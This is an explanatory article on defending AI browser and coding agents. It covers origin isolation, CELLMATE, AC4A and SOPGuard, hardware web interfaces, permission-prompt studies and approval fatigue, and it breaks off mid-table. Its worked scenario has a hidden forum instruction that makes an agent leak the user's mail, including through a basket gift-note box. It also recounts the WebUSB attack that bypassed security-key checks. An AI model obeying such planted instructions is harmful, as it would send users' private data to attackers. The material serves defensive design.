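Web addresses need their own check because an agent can leak data just by opening one. If it puts a user's name into an address on an attacker's site, that site receives the name with the request. Chrome therefore applies a fixed rule that restricts addresses written by the model to known, public ones. When the agent or a page tries to move to a new origin, Chrome also checks whether the move is relevant, using a variant of the User Alignment Critic, a model that reviews the agent's actions.

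The protection depends heavily on the gating function, which uses a model's judgement of relevance to help decide which origins go on a list. The browser can then enforce the list without relying on the planning model. Roesner and Kohlbrenner point out that Google has not made clear how it determines relevance or how well the method resists malicious input. Keeping web content away from the function helps, but the planning model has read that content and still chooses which origins to propose.

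Parker also said that the first version tracked only the read-writable list, because Google wanted to see how the limits affected real tasks before adding more. That version could restrict where an agent clicked and typed, but it lacked the separate list meant to restrict what the agent read. This fits the Washington result, in which Chrome with Gemini was still reading other sites' frames weeks after the announcement.

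Google has since given its agents more to do. It launched Chrome's "auto browse" agent on 28 January 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Google Chrome’s AI Agent Can Now Browse Web on Behalf of Users* (2026). In July it connected Chrome to Gemini Spark, an assistant that can use the owner's logged-in accounts and saved credentials with permission, according to Sood's *Gemini Spark now works with Chrome* (2026).

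The record on the missing list is less clear. *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, 2026), Google's August account of the same defences, describes limiting an agent to origins strictly relevant to its task but does not mention separate lists for reading and writing. In November Google proposed restricted sessions for Chrome in which agents would need authorization to browse, click or run scripts, according to Qué!'s *Google le pone correa a los agentes IA de Chrome* (2026). That proposal does not show that the December 2025 design is complete.

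### Narrower rules for agents

Even the complete design would treat each origin as a unit, so an agent allowed to open emails could also delete them. Two research prototypes offer finer control. CELLMATE checks requests to websites, and AC4A controls access to particular pieces of data.

CELLMATE uses an *agent sitemap*, a list that explains what each request to a website does. For a shop, it might identify one request as "view cart" and another as "place order". The website's developers or another trusted party then write rules, such as allowing an order only if it costs less than a set amount. A language model that sees the user's task but no web content selects the rules that fit. The user confirms them, and the browser enforces them until the task ends. CELLMATE can also count requests, so that an agent with a $50 limit cannot place two $49 orders.

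To test enforcement, Meng and colleagues assumed that an attacker already had full control of the agent. The permitted task was to read and write comments on GitLab, a site for software projects. Instead of using a hijacked model, they ran 12 scripts that directly attempted an attacker's goals, such as deleting projects or stealing access tokens. CELLMATE blocked all 12. Every script needed an action that the rules forbade, so the test did not measure the harm an attacker could do with a permitted comment.

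The same study tested how well three models choose the rules. All three selected the right ones for more than 94% of tasks in each of three website categories. Supplying values such as a spending limit was harder. On 32 shopping tasks, the models got both the rules and the values right 81% to 97% of the time. The user's confirmation could catch some of the remaining errors.

*AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) lets users grant an agent access to part of an account. For example, it divides a calendar into years, months and days. A user can let the agent read June without letting it read July or create events. AC4A covers the forbidden parts of a web page with dark boxes before the agent sees the page. The same grants apply if the agent uses the calendar through a programming interface instead.

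In a flight-booking demonstration, AC4A blocked access to July when the user had granted access only to June. It then blocked the booking until the user approved that particular flight, and the credit card until the user approved that too. The evidence is this demonstration and a tic-tac-toe game. Sharma and Grossman do not report delay measurements or a success rate on a larger set of tasks, so readers cannot compare AC4A's performance with CELLMATE's.

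AC4A and CELLMATE both need someone to describe each website and update the description when the site changes. Sharma and Grossman consider this upkeep AC4A's most significant practical limitation. If part of a page has no description, AC4A leaves it visible to the agent. CELLMATE blocks sites unrelated to the task by default, but where a sitemap is incomplete, the user is no safer than without it. CELLMATE can express a price limit directly, whereas AC4A currently has to define cheap and expensive purchases as separate resources. AC4A can hide one part of a page while showing the rest, which CELLMATE cannot do once it has let a page load, because it works on whole requests.

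Other schemes follow the web's original policy more closely. Trail of Bits suggests listing the origin of everything in the chat. An agent with no origins on its list could contact any site, an agent with one could contact only that site, and an agent with two or more could contact none. The rule is easy to check, but it prevents most tasks that combine information from several sites.

Wang and colleagues built a more permissive system called SOPGuard. It labels data with its origin, carries the labels over to whatever the model writes, and asks the user before the agent enters labelled data on a different site. Its protection therefore depends on the user giving the right answer. In their benchmark, it reduced leaks to zero and increased running time by between 2.07% and 5.79%.

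Trail of Bits also recommends logged-out browsing as a short-term measure, because it keeps users' private website data out of the chat. A user can log back in to a particular site, but the agent then regains access to that account.

### A mailbox, a shop and a forum

A user might ask an agent, "Put everything on my sister's camping list in my shopping basket, and choose the stove that people on the hiking forum recommend." The list is in the user's email, so the agent has to give the shop item names from the email and the name of a stove from the forum. It has no reason to post anything on the forum.

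Suppose a reply on the forum contains a hidden instruction to collect the user's recent mail and pass it on. The table shows how each scheme's rules apply to the task, assuming the model obeys the instruction and someone has written the descriptions that CELLMATE and AC4A need.

| Scheme | Can the agent fill the basket? | Can it post mail on the forum? | Can unrelated mail reach the shop? |
|---|---|---|---|
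| No separation | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| One-origin rule | No | No | No |
| Agent Origin Sets, full design | Yes | Only if the forum is writable | Yes |
| CELLMATE | Yes | No | Yes, through permitted requests |
| AC4A | Yes | No | Only mail the user has let it read |
| SOPGuard | If the user confirms | If the user confirms | If the user confirms |
| Logged-out browsing | If the user pastes in the list | It has no mail to post | No |

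Agent Origin Sets can prevent the forum post by making the forum read-only. But if the recommendation is on the second page of the discussion and the agent has to click to reach it, the forum must be writable, which also lets the agent click "reply". CELLMATE can allow the request that loads the next page and forbid the one that posts a reply.

The route from the mailbox to the shop is harder to close because the task needs it. The shop may also let customers write public reviews or send questions to sellers, one of whom could be the attacker. Under Agent Origin Sets, the agent may type in any of those places once the shop is writable. CELLMATE can restrict the agent to changing the basket, which removes the obvious ways of sending a message. But if the basket has a gift-note box, the agent could still put a password-reset code there, because CELLMATE does not track where the text in a permitted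 request came from.

SOPGuard does track that, but the camping list and the reset code both come from the mailbox, so the user would get a warning for either and would have to notice the difference in the text. AC4A reduces the problem by limiting what the agent can read. If the user grants access only to the sister's message, the agent never reads the reset code and cannot leak it. But the user must know in advance which message the agent needs, and must remember to withdraw the grant later, because grants in AC4A last until someone removes them.

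Splitting the task between two agents would help further. One could read the forum while logged out and return only the name of a stove. The other, with access to the sister's message and the basket, could check that name against the shop's catalogue before using it. The forum reply and the user's mail would then never appear in the same prompt. A hostile reply could still make the first agent choose a bad stove, but the user can see that in the basket before paying.

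## Exposure: deciding whether to offer a capability at all

Exposure, the choice of which capabilities to offer, comes before any permission prompt. If a browser has no interface for USB devices, a web page cannot ask to use one, and an attacker cannot talk the user into agreeing. But the feature is then unavailable to everyone, including people with a good use for it.

Browser makers have argued most about access to hardware. Since 2015 Chrome has added interfaces that let a page exchange data directly with a device: Web MIDI for musical instruments, Web Bluetooth, WebUSB, WebHID for equipment such as keyboards and game controllers, and Web Serial. A serial port is a simple connection that carries a stream of bytes in each direction. Circuit boards, 3D printers and many industrial machines still use one, often over a USB cable.

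### The case for device access

Much of the demand came from people who already had the hardware. In *Serial API*, the Chromium engineer reillyg (2018) proposed reviving a draft interface that Mozilla had begun. Arduino's chief information officer replied that the company had more than 500,000 users, most of them with boards that could not use WebUSB. A supporter from micro:bit, which makes small computers for schools, counted over 1.7 million boards with the same problem. Without a browser interface, the boards' owners had to install a separate program, which can be difficult in a school.

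Chromium's main protection is a *chooser*. The page requests a type of device, the browser lists the matching ones, and the user picks one. The browser reveals only that device to the page, so picking it also gives consent. Google can also block a dangerous device in every copy of Chrome. A reviewer in the Chromium discussion that approved Web Serial gave this ability as a reason to launch it, but later noted that the block works only on devices that identify themselves.

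In *Hardware and the web*, Leenheer argues that a web page with device access can only be judged fairly against the program a user would otherwise install. That program may come from an unknown developer and can do almost anything on the computer, while a web page runs in a sandbox with a limited interface. Leenheer had seen no real attacks through the device interfaces and thought attackers had easier options, such as persuading people to download a malicious app. Smashing Magazine's *Should The Web Expose Hardware Capabilities?* (2021) describes a broader argument called the platform adjacency theory, which holds that the web will become less and less relevant if browsers keep refusing to do things that people expect of computers, while native apps carry the same risks.

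The comparison with native apps is apt for someone who is going to program a circuit board anyway. It is less apt for people who own a vulnerable device and follow links all day but would never install software for it, because exposing the capability gives them a new risk without replacing an old one.

### WebKit's 16 refusals

WebKit is the engine in Apple's Safari. Its developers worry about *fingerprinting*, which means recognising a visitor from a combination of small details about their device. They try milder remedies first. For example, they put motion sensors behind a permission and stopped pages from detecting fonts that users had installed themselves. If they find no safe way to offer an interface, they leave it out. WebKit lists 16 interfaces that it has refused because of "fingerprinting, security, and other concerns":

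| Kind | Refused interfaces |
|---|---|
| Connections to devices | Web Bluetooth, Web Bluetooth Scanning, Web MIDI, Web NFC, WebHID, Web Serial, WebUSB |
| Sensors and location | Magnetometer, ambient light, proximity, background geolocation |
| Facts about the computer or its user | Device memory, network information, battery status, user idle detection, a check for copy-protected displays |

Fingerprinting is a good reason to refuse interfaces that report facts about the computer, because those facts differ between users and a page could collect them without the user noticing. It is a weaker reason to refuse Web Serial because, as Leenheer points out, the page gets no information until the user picks a device from the chooser, and someone trying to track users would hardly want to show them a dialogue. The security objection is more serious, but WebKit's list does not explain it for each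 interface. Leenheer also hints that Apple has its own reasons to overlook the risks of native apps, but offers no evidence about Apple's motives.

The refusal had wide effects because, when Leenheer wrote, Apple required every iPhone browser to use Apple's own engine. iPhone users who disagreed with Apple could not switch to a browser that offered the feature.

### Mozilla's objection

Mozilla, which makes Firefox, doubted that a prompt could make device access safe. In the Mozilla position paper *Reexamining Consent*, Thomson and Caceres (2018) call it irresponsible to use consent to offload responsibility for a feature's safety. They want browsers to limit the consequences of a bad choice and let people notice, stop and, if possible, reverse them.

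In 2020 Mozilla applied similar reasoning to raw device access. A user may understand that a site wants to connect to a Bluetooth keyboard, but is unlikely to guess that the connection could expose stored passwords or let the site encrypt the hard drive. Mozilla concluded that no prompt could reasonably convey such risks. An early Mozilla review, *WebAPI/Security/WebUSB*, had rated the threat from USB access "Critical" and found no use for such access in ordinary web pages.

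Supporters of Web Serial offered medical examples. Tantek Çelik of Mozilla replied in 2020 that the greater potential harm and more vulnerable systems in these examples were reasons to expose fewer risky features.

### How Web Serial reached Firefox

Google launched Web Serial in Chrome 89 in March 2021, although Mozilla and WebKit opposed it. Two years later, Google asked W3C's Technical Architecture Group (TAG), which reviews new web features, about extending it to more Bluetooth devices. A Chrome engineer told the group that peak use of Web Serial in the past year was more than four times its earlier level, and that schools were using it for robotics. W3C TAG's *Bluetooth RFCOMM in Web Serial API* (2023) records the verdict as "satisfied with concerns". The reviewers were happy with the design but worried that other browser makers did not support the underlying interfaces.

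Meanwhile, some Firefox users were installing Chrome to set up their devices. A request by ali1234 on Mozilla's suggestion forum drew 119 comments. In one, Paulus Schoutsen, president of the Open Home Foundation, wrote that some of these users kept using Chrome afterwards. He also argued that Web Serial helps people build smart homes that keep their data private. A reviewer quoted in W3C TAG's *Serial API* had made a similar point in 2019, contrasting home-built gadgets with mass-produced ones that intrude on privacy.

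The forum request also described a side effect of Mozilla's refusal. To use Arduino's web editor in Firefox, people had to install a program that ran a small web server on their own computer and relayed data between the page and the serial port. ali1234 could not tell whether anything protected that connection. Chromium had listed replacing such servers among Web Serial's benefits. Despite Mozilla's refusal, then, some websites still reached serial ports, by a route that no browser maker had designed for the purpose.

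A similar workaround exists for WebHID. A third-party add-on, last updated in August 2026 and available on Mozilla's download site, brings the interface to Firefox. It requires access to the user's data on all websites and permission to exchange messages with other programs, which is far more than a site needs to configure one keyboard.

Mozilla found a compromise for Web MIDI, which it had prototyped in 2017 but held back. *Intent to ship* (Holley, 2022) explains that MIDI devices are "not generally hardened against adversarial input", so access is safe only if the user trusts the site, whereas web browsing is supposed to be safe even on untrustworthy sites. People already give software extra trust by installing it, so Firefox 108 generated an add-on for each site that requested MIDI access, and the user had to install it before the site could get access. At the time, Chrome gave MIDI access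 to any site without asking.

Stoll (2025), in *Intent to prototype*, proposed the same arrangement for Web Serial. In April, Stoll (2026), in *Intent to ship*, announced that Firefox 151 would turn it on for desktop computers, and Mozilla released that version on 19 May, according to MDN's *Firefox 151 release notes for developers* (2026). Mozilla's *Announcing Web Serial Support in Firefox* describes the steps:

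1. A website asks to use a serial port.
2. The first time a site asks, Firefox explains the risk in more detail than an ordinary prompt and asks the user to install the site's add-on.
3. The user picks one port or refuses.
4. The site can use that port, but never receives a list of the others.

If an organisation manages Firefox with any policies, Web Serial stays off unless an administrator allows it, according to Mozilla's guide for administrators.

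### What changed Mozilla's mind

Mozilla's announcements cite no new evidence that serial devices can withstand an attack, and Stoll's December 2025 proposal still described them as unhardened. Mozilla's help page *Site Permission Add-ons* warns that a site with this kind of access could physically damage a device, make irreversible changes or use the information it gets to identify the user.

Mozilla had changed its safeguards more than its view of the danger. By late 2025 it had three years' experience with the add-on step, and users were still asking for Web Serial. Mozilla also thought the interface had a good chance of becoming a standard because of its scope and long trial. Chrome's five years of deployment may also have reassured Mozilla, but no review of Chrome's safety record appears in the announcements.

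By Thomson and Caceres's standard, the result is mixed. Users can see and manage the add-on in Firefox's settings, but they may not be able to repair a damaged device. The explanation also remains a problem. One rewording of the MIDI prompts suggested on Mozilla's bug tracker includes a warning of danger and advice to continue only "if you trust this site". Most people can understand that advice, but they would still trust a convincing fake site. Mozilla's announcements contain no data on whether an installation step makes people judge sites more carefully.

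In April 2026 Stoll still listed WebKit as opposed. Google has continued to expand support, and Chrome 158 brought WebHID to Android in November 2026, as Web Standards reported.

### Security keys and WebUSB

The clearest test of Chromium's approach came in 2018 and involved security keys, small devices that help prove who is logging in. X41 D-Sec's *How to Protect Against WebUSB U2F Phishing* (2018) explains that under the U2F standard, the browser checks the site's domain as part of the login. A fake Gmail page therefore cannot get a response that the real Gmail would accept.

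In February 2018 Markus Vervier and Michele Orrù showed that WebUSB, which Chrome had turned on by default five months earlier, could be used to bypass this check. Yubico's *Security advisory YSA-2018-02* (2018) explains why. A security key cannot identify the website making a request, so it relies on the browser to check. WebUSB let a page communicate with the key directly, without that check, and get it to approve a login for a different site. The user had to allow the connection and touch the key, but someone who believed the fake page was real might well do both.

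Yubico, which makes security keys, found that operating systems did not consistently reserve sensitive USB devices for their own use, although Google had assumed they would. On Windows and Mac, Yubico's researchers could bypass the check on every U2F key they tested, including other manufacturers' keys.

On 6 March 2018 Google switched off WebUSB remotely, then restored it the next day with a blocklist of known security keys. In late May, Chrome 67 also blocked whole classes of device, including smart cards, storage, audio and video. Unlike the blocklist, the class filter could protect models that Google did not know about. Rudenberg, a critic whom Wired interviewed, said Google should never have released WebUSB in that form because users could not be expected to understand the risk.

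Web pages could already use a security key safely by asking the browser for a login response, because the browser would check the site first. WebUSB exposed the same key through a more general interface that skipped the check. A reviewer therefore has to ask both what a new interface adds and which existing protections it might bypass.

### Batteries, files and home networks

The Battery Status interface let a web page read a device's remaining charge and estimated battery life. Its designers thought this too harmless to need a permission. In 2015 researchers showed that the readings could help a tracker recognise the same device on different sites for a short time, and in 2016 others found tracking scripts that collected them. Mozilla withdrew the interface from web pages in Firefox 52, in 2017, while Chrome kept it. Thomson and Caceres mention battery tracking when discussing risks that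 even browser makers struggle to foresee.

Chrome's File System Access interface, launched in 2020, lets a page edit the files in a folder that the user selects. In a 2023 research demonstration, a team led by Harun Oz at Florida International University showed that a malicious web application could use this access to encrypt the files, as ransomware does. The damage could spread to cloud storage if the folder was synced, and the attack also worked on external drives and shared network folders. The problem is hard to remove because a photo editor needs permission to change photos, and the same permission lets a malicious one ruin them.

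For decades, a web page could send requests to the router or printer on a user's home network, or to another program on the same computer, without anyone having to approve it. The same-origin policy usually kept the page from reading the reply, but the request alone could do harm. Attackers used hostile pages to change router settings so that a correctly typed bank address led to a fake site.

In June 2025, researchers reported that Meta and Yandex had used scripts on ordinary websites to pass identifiers to their own apps on the same Android phone. This let the companies link people's web browsing to their accounts. In October 2025, Chrome 142 began asking for permission before a public website could contact the local network. Many legitimate products already relied on such connections, including relay programs like Arduino's, so Google could not simply block them.

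### Four tests for a reviewer

These cases suggest four questions to ask before exposing a capability:

- **How narrow is the interface?** A request for a login response from a security key allows one action. Raw USB access allows anything the device will accept.
- **Was the device or service built to face hostile input?** Public websites expect attacks. Musical instruments and many home routers were designed on the assumption that whoever could reach them was friendly.
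- **Can someone undo the harm?** Closing a tab stops a noisy page. It does not restore an encrypted photo or repair a device with damaged software.
- **Can a layperson grasp the risk?** Most people understand what it means to share their location. Few would guess that a battery reading could help a company track them.

A capability can do well on one test and badly on another. People understand location sharing but cannot take back a location they have already shared. The tests also leave out the capability's benefits and what people will do if the platform refuses to offer it. When Mozilla refused to support Web Serial, some users were left with a less protected local server, so a reviewer should compare the proposed interface with the likely workaround.

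### Shells and single-purpose functions

An agent's tools are the interfaces that its developer has exposed to it. A shell is the most general of these. Suppose a user wants an agent to rename holiday photos by date. With an unrestricted shell, the agent can do this, but it can also delete the photos, install software or upload the whole folder. A function that accepts a photo and a new name, never overwrites files and records the old names lets the agent do nothing except rename photos. If the agent has only this function and hidden text in a photo misleads it, the worst result is bad file names, which the user can change back.

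However, someone has to write each function. A coding agent may run hundreds of programs, and its developer cannot foresee every command that a project will need, so the agent needs a shell, preferably in a sandbox. Hardware makers wanted Web Serial for a similar reason, because it works with many devices that no browser maker has heard of.

A tool can carry hostile input both to the service it calls and back to the model. If an attacker misleads the agent, the tool may send the attacker's commands to the service. An online shop is built to handle strange requests and checks prices and stock itself, but a company's internal database or a home heating controller may accept commands from any caller. The model may be more vulnerable than the service, because the text a tool returns can contain prompt injections.

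### WebMCP's labels

WebMCP is an experimental system that lets a website offer functions to agents in the browser. Instead of clicking through a travel site's forms, for example, an agent could call a function that searches for flights. In its security guidance, Google (2026) asks developers to add labels to their tools where appropriate:

| Label | When a developer should use it | How it should help |
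|---|---|---|
| Read-only | The tool changes nothing | The agent can better decide when to ask for confirmation |
| Consequential | The action is significant or irreversible, such as a money transfer | The agent or browser can ask the user first |
| Untrusted content | The result includes text from users or outside sources | The agent knows to treat the text with more caution |

The labels partly overlap with the reviewer's tests, but they are hints from the site's own developer. A dishonest site could label a payment as read-only, and an honest developer could forget that a product listing includes customer reviews. An agent should therefore be more willing to add a safeguard because of a label than to remove one.

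WebMCP also makes a tool available only to agents by default, and other sites cannot see or call it unless the developer lists their origins. Google advises care even with read-only tools, because a list of someone's favourite products reveals something about them. None of the three labels marks a result as private.

### Dangerous combinations

A set of tools can be dangerous even if each one seems acceptable alone. In June 2025 Willison described a "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send information out. An agent with all three can read an attacker's instruction, collect the private data and send it to the attacker. Removing any one of them prevents this kind of theft. On the web, a hostile page already has the last two, so the same-origin policy removes its access to private data.

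Which part to remove depends on the agent's task. Logged-out browsing removes the private data. An agent that summarises email needs private data and has to read strangers' text, so its developer should remove the ways of sending information out, including the ability to open arbitrary web addresses. Willison's rule covers only data theft. An agent with a shell and no network connection can still follow a hostile instruction to delete files.

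### Four tools, scored

A developer is building an assistant for household errands and has four tools in mind. A reviewer might score them like this:

| Proposed tool | Narrow interface | Ready for hostile input | Reversible harm | Clear risk | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run any shell command | Poor | Poor | Poor | Poor | Leave it out |
| Search the whole mailbox | Fair | Poor | Fair | Fair | Limit it to chosen senders |
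| Send an email to anyone | Fair | Fair | Poor | Good | Save a draft instead |
| Add a product to a shop basket | Good | Good | Good | Good | Offer it |

The mailbox search changes nothing, but it exposes the model to strangers' text, and any private information that leaks as a result cannot be made private again. Sending an email is easy to understand, but the message cannot be recalled. Adding up a tool's scores would therefore be misleading, because one poor score can be reason enough to redesign the tool.

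The mailbox search and the email tool are also riskier together than apart, because the search supplies private data and untrusted content, and the email tool can send that data out. If the assistant can only save drafts, no email goes out until the user presses "send", though the user still has to read the draft and check the recipient. Limiting the search to chosen senders reduces both the private data and the hostile text that reach the model.

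An unrestricted shell can supply all three parts of Willison's combination by itself, and a household assistant has little need for one. A coding agent has to run tests, so the reviewer might allow it a shell in a sandbox with no network access.

The basket tool's scores are justified only if the developer limits its input to a product number and a quantity, with no gift note.

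## Permission prompts: what happens when users are asked

Two of the household assistant's tools were safe only if the user checked something, such as the recipient of a draft email. Browsers and phones depend on a similar check when they show a permission prompt. For the user's answer to count as consent, four conditions have to hold:

- The user notices the request.
- The user understands what it would allow.
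- The user can refuse and still get on with the task.
- The user does refuse when the request is dangerous.

Each condition depends on the one before it, since users can't understand a request they never saw. The last condition is the hardest to measure, because a count of approvals includes both dangerous and harmless requests, and most are harmless.

### Noticing the request

In 2011 Android listed an app's permissions once, on the last page before installation. *Android Permissions* (Felt, Ha and colleagues, 2012) tested whether people read the list. The researchers surveyed 308 Android users recruited through adverts inside apps, and watched another 25 people install apps on their own phones in a coffee shop. They introduced themselves to the second group as computer science students and did not mention their interest in security, so that nobody would look at the permissions just to please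 them.

In both groups, about 17% looked at the list. Of the 24 observed participants who had previously installed an app on their own, four looked at the list, ten knew about it but ignored it, and ten didn't know it existed. Three of the ten who ignored it said they used to read it. One participant had worried about apps that requested her location until she saw how many did.

Some people miss browser prompts even though the prompts appear while they are using a page. *Websites Need Your Permission Too* (Harbach, 2024) combined usage data from more than 100 million desktop copies of Chrome with 25,706 answers to short questionnaires, which appeared about five seconds after the user had dealt with a prompt. Of the people who had ignored a prompt, 30.4% said they had not noticed it. Of those who had just allowed a site to send notifications, 15.8% said they could not remember what they had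 done. Fewer than 2% of the people invited took part, so these percentages are rough.

The harm from inattention depends on the default. A Chrome user who misses a prompt might lose a feature but grants nothing, because ignoring the prompt amounts to refusing it. In 2011, an Android user who missed the permission list and pressed "install" granted everything on it.

### Understanding the request

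Felt and colleagues also asked survey respondents three multiple-choice questions about what particular permissions allowed. Only 3% answered all three correctly. The marking was strict, and just over half of the answers included at least one correct choice, so many people partly understood the permissions, often from the large category headings. Android put the permission to make phone calls under "Services that cost you money", and almost as many people thought it let an app charge their credit card as thought it let the app place calls.

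People had particular trouble working out what an app could not do. The researchers asked each person in the coffee shop whether an app they had recently used could send text messages without their knowledge. Nine of the 25 answered correctly, which is no better than guessing. One person who answered incorrectly had some experience writing Android apps. He did not know whether sending texts needed its own permission, so he assumed that two other permissions covered it. Android had 134 permissions at the time, and a user would have had to know most of them to be sure what was missing from a list.

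The researchers recommended that warnings describe a risk instead of a resource. "Full Internet access", for example, could become "use your data plan". They also wanted Android to hide permissions that carried no clear risk, because people who see needless warnings learn to skip warnings.

Many users also cannot tell who is asking. Harbach and Johnson (2026) showed Chrome users pieces of interface and asked where they came from. The users identified the source correctly in 53% of cases on phones and 55% on computers. Someone who cannot tell a browser's dialogue from other parts of the screen has trouble knowing whether the browser will enforce a refusal.

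A coding agent's prompt usually shows the exact command it plans to run. The command is more precise than Android's headings, but judging it takes more knowledge. A command that deletes all temporary files may be harmless in one folder and do serious damage in another. A command that runs a Python script does not show the script's contents, so even an expert has to open the file to know what they are approving.

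### Refusing without losing the task

Android's 2011 design made people either accept every permission or cancel the installation, so refusing any permission meant giving up the app. In the survey, 57% of respondents said they had at some point rejected an app because of its permissions. In interviews that asked for details, only five of 25 people could describe such a case.

Refusing notifications on the web is much cheaper, because a news article reads the same without them. Google's researchers measured how people respond in *"Shhh...be quiet!" Reducing the Unwanted Interruptions of Notification Permission Prompts on Chrome*, by Bilogrevic, Engedy and colleagues (2021). Notifications accounted for 74% of all the permission prompts that Chrome showed, and users granted them less often than any other permission. The study covered more than 300 million users over ten days. The table gives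 the average user's responses:

| Response to a notification prompt | Desktop | Android |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed it | 12% | 23% |
| Blocked it | 15% | 54% |
| Closed it without choosing | 37% | 19% |
| Ignored it | 36% | 3% |

On desktop computers, people could keep reading with the prompt open, and most did not answer it. On Android, they could not use the page until they responded. Android users blocked far more requests than desktop users, but also allowed about twice as many. Some may have pressed "Allow" only to reach the page, though the researchers could not separate the effect of the design from other differences between phones and computers. In Mozilla's own test, users accepted an even smaller share, about 1% of notification prompts in Firefox, according to How-To Geek.

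Most refusals seem to be deliberate. In Harbach's questionnaires, 80% of the people who blocked a request gave at least one considered reason, such as not needing the feature or not trusting the site. Of the people who allowed a request, 73% gave a considered reason, but 9.1% thought the site would not work otherwise and 6.2% wanted the prompt to go away, neither of which is meaningful consent.

### Chrome's quieter prompt

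Google redesigned Chrome's notification prompt so that people who did not want notifications would not have to respond. On desktop, the quieter prompt is a small crossed-out bell in the address bar. On Android, it is a slim bar that leaves the page usable. Both show that Chrome has blocked the site's notifications and let the user click through to allow them.

Google first tried several versions on people who use Chrome's test releases. When everyone in a group saw a quieter version, the share of requests they allowed fell by 79% to 98%, depending on the design. Some people presumably wanted the notifications and never found the bell, while others might have clicked "Allow" only out of habit. We can't tell from these figures how many people were in each group, but a prompt's prominence strongly affects how often people agree to it.

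Google therefore kept the ordinary prompt for most requests. Chrome switched to the quieter one for people who had blocked three requests in a row within 28 days, a rule that a machine-learning model later replaced. It also used the quieter prompt on a list of sites where an unusually large share of visitors chose "Block". About 30% of visitors to those sites still saw the ordinary prompt, so that Google could take a site off the list if people began to accept its requests.

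In March 2020 the company tested this arrangement on more than 40 million users for ten days. Half could get the quieter prompt. On Android, the share of requests that the average user blocked fell from 56.1% to 38.5%, and the share they ignored rose from 4% to 20%. The share they allowed fell only slightly, from 20.1% to 19.1%. The changes on desktop were smaller. Overall, Bilogrevic and colleagues report up to 30% fewer unnecessary actions and a drop of less than 5% in the rate of granted requests.

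Google chose the two groups at random, so the new design very likely caused the difference. But the trial measured interruptions and did not test whether people read the remaining prompts more carefully.

*Don't Interrupt Me* (Harbach, Bilogrevic and colleagues, 2024) later surveyed about 13,100 people in 156 countries about the change. Of these, 84% found the quieter treatment at least moderately helpful, and 51% had not noticed the quieted prompt. Missing the prompt is a good outcome if the user would have refused the notifications anyway, but it would be a bad one for a video call, where the user needs to find the camera prompt.

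### Warnings that did stop people

*Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) used 25.4 million warnings that Firefox and Chrome showed during ordinary browsing to test whether people click through every warning, as many security researchers then believed. Most of the evidence for that belief came from small laboratory studies of warning designs that browser makers had since replaced.

These warnings filled the whole page and discouraged the user from continuing. Some concerned sites on a list of known malware or phishing pages. Others appeared when the browser could not verify a site's certificate, the file that proves a site's identity on an encrypted connection. The table gives the share of warnings that people overrode:

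| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Bad certificate | 33.0% | 70.2% |

At least three-quarters of the people who saw the malware and phishing warnings heeded them. These warnings were almost always right, because the list of sites that triggered them contained very few harmless ones. Certificate warnings often came from a mistake by the site's owner, so a person who overrode one usually came to no harm.

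Chrome's certificate warning did so much worse than Firefox's partly because Firefox stored a user's decision to trust a certificate, while Chrome showed the same warning on every visit. Someone who visited one misconfigured site nine times would add nine overrides to Chrome's total and only one to Firefox's. Chrome also did not let people override the warning on some important sites, such as PayPal, where they might have been more careful. Akhawe and Felt estimate that this could explain up to 15 points of the 37-point gap.

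Extra clicks did little to deter people. Overriding a malware warning took two clicks in Chrome and one in Firefox, yet Chrome users did it more often. Firefox's certificate warning took three clicks, but 84% of the people who made the first two also made the third, apparently because they had already decided to proceed.

Repetition seems to have mattered more. Chrome's most common certificate error was an unrecognised issuer. People overrode 82% of those warnings, about half of them within 1.7 seconds. They overrode 57% of the warnings about expired certificates, which were rarer, and took longer over them. This fits the idea that people pay less attention to frequent warnings, although the two errors also differ in other ways.

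The successful warnings were rare, usually correct, and about something most people recognise as bad. A coding agent's prompts appear many times a day and are nearly always for harmless commands.

### Approvals in Claude Code

*Approval fatigue* is the decline in people's attention when they are asked to approve many requests, nearly all of them harmless. The best data on it for agents come from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). Claude Code users approved 97% of permission prompts for single actions, but rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for a piece of work.

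The 97% approval rate alone can't show that many people click without reading, though Anthropic takes it as a sign that they do. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 requests, ten of them dangerous. A careful user refuses those ten, along with 290 harmless commands that would have wasted time. A careless user approves all ten and refuses 300 other commands that look slow or irrelevant. Both users approve 97% of the requests, but only the careful one prevents any harm.

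Users' settings are better evidence because they show people choosing not to be asked. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a standing rule that let Claude run certain shell commands without a prompt. Most of these rules were very broad. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% allowed anything run through an interpreter such as Python. The second type is hardly narrower than the first, since a Python program can delete files or send them to a stranger. Someone who writes such a rule to avoid approving each test run also approves everything else Python can do.

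In Anthropic's figures, a quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips permission checks, and 62% of users had at some time either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. Some of them may have been working inside a sandbox or on a machine with nothing valuable on it, where skipping the prompts is reasonable. The figures do not separate those users from people who bypassed the checks on their main computer.

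People who know the risks also approve actions carelessly. *From Delegation to Action Approval*, a November 2026 study of developers who use coding agents, found that more than 60% were very or extremely concerned about leaked secrets, excessive permissions and unsafe commands. Those who had heard of more incidents were no more careful about approvals. Among developers who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Developers in safety-critical work reported more such approvals than other developers for six of the seven types of action in the survey.

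These habits are self-reported, but respondents had little reason to make themselves sound careless. Developers may also have a sensible reason to treat code and commands differently. Code stays in a file, where colleagues and automated tests can check it later, while a command takes effect at once. A command is therefore more urgent to read, and also easier to forget once it has run.

### The trial of 1,053 testers

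Testing whether people refuse dangerous requests requires knowing which requests are dangerous, so Anthropic planted some. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what they understood to be a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but didn't know which behaviour was of interest. They worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects.

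Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command, and Anthropic recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving the command caused no damage. Anthropic also gave the same 1,053 commands to the automated reviewer in Claude Code's auto mode, a model that allows or blocks actions in the user's place.

The testers stopped 143 of the commands, or 13.6%. The reviewer stopped 937, or 89%. From the totals and the overlap that Anthropic reports, one can work out all four combinations:

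| | Reviewer blocked it | Reviewer allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
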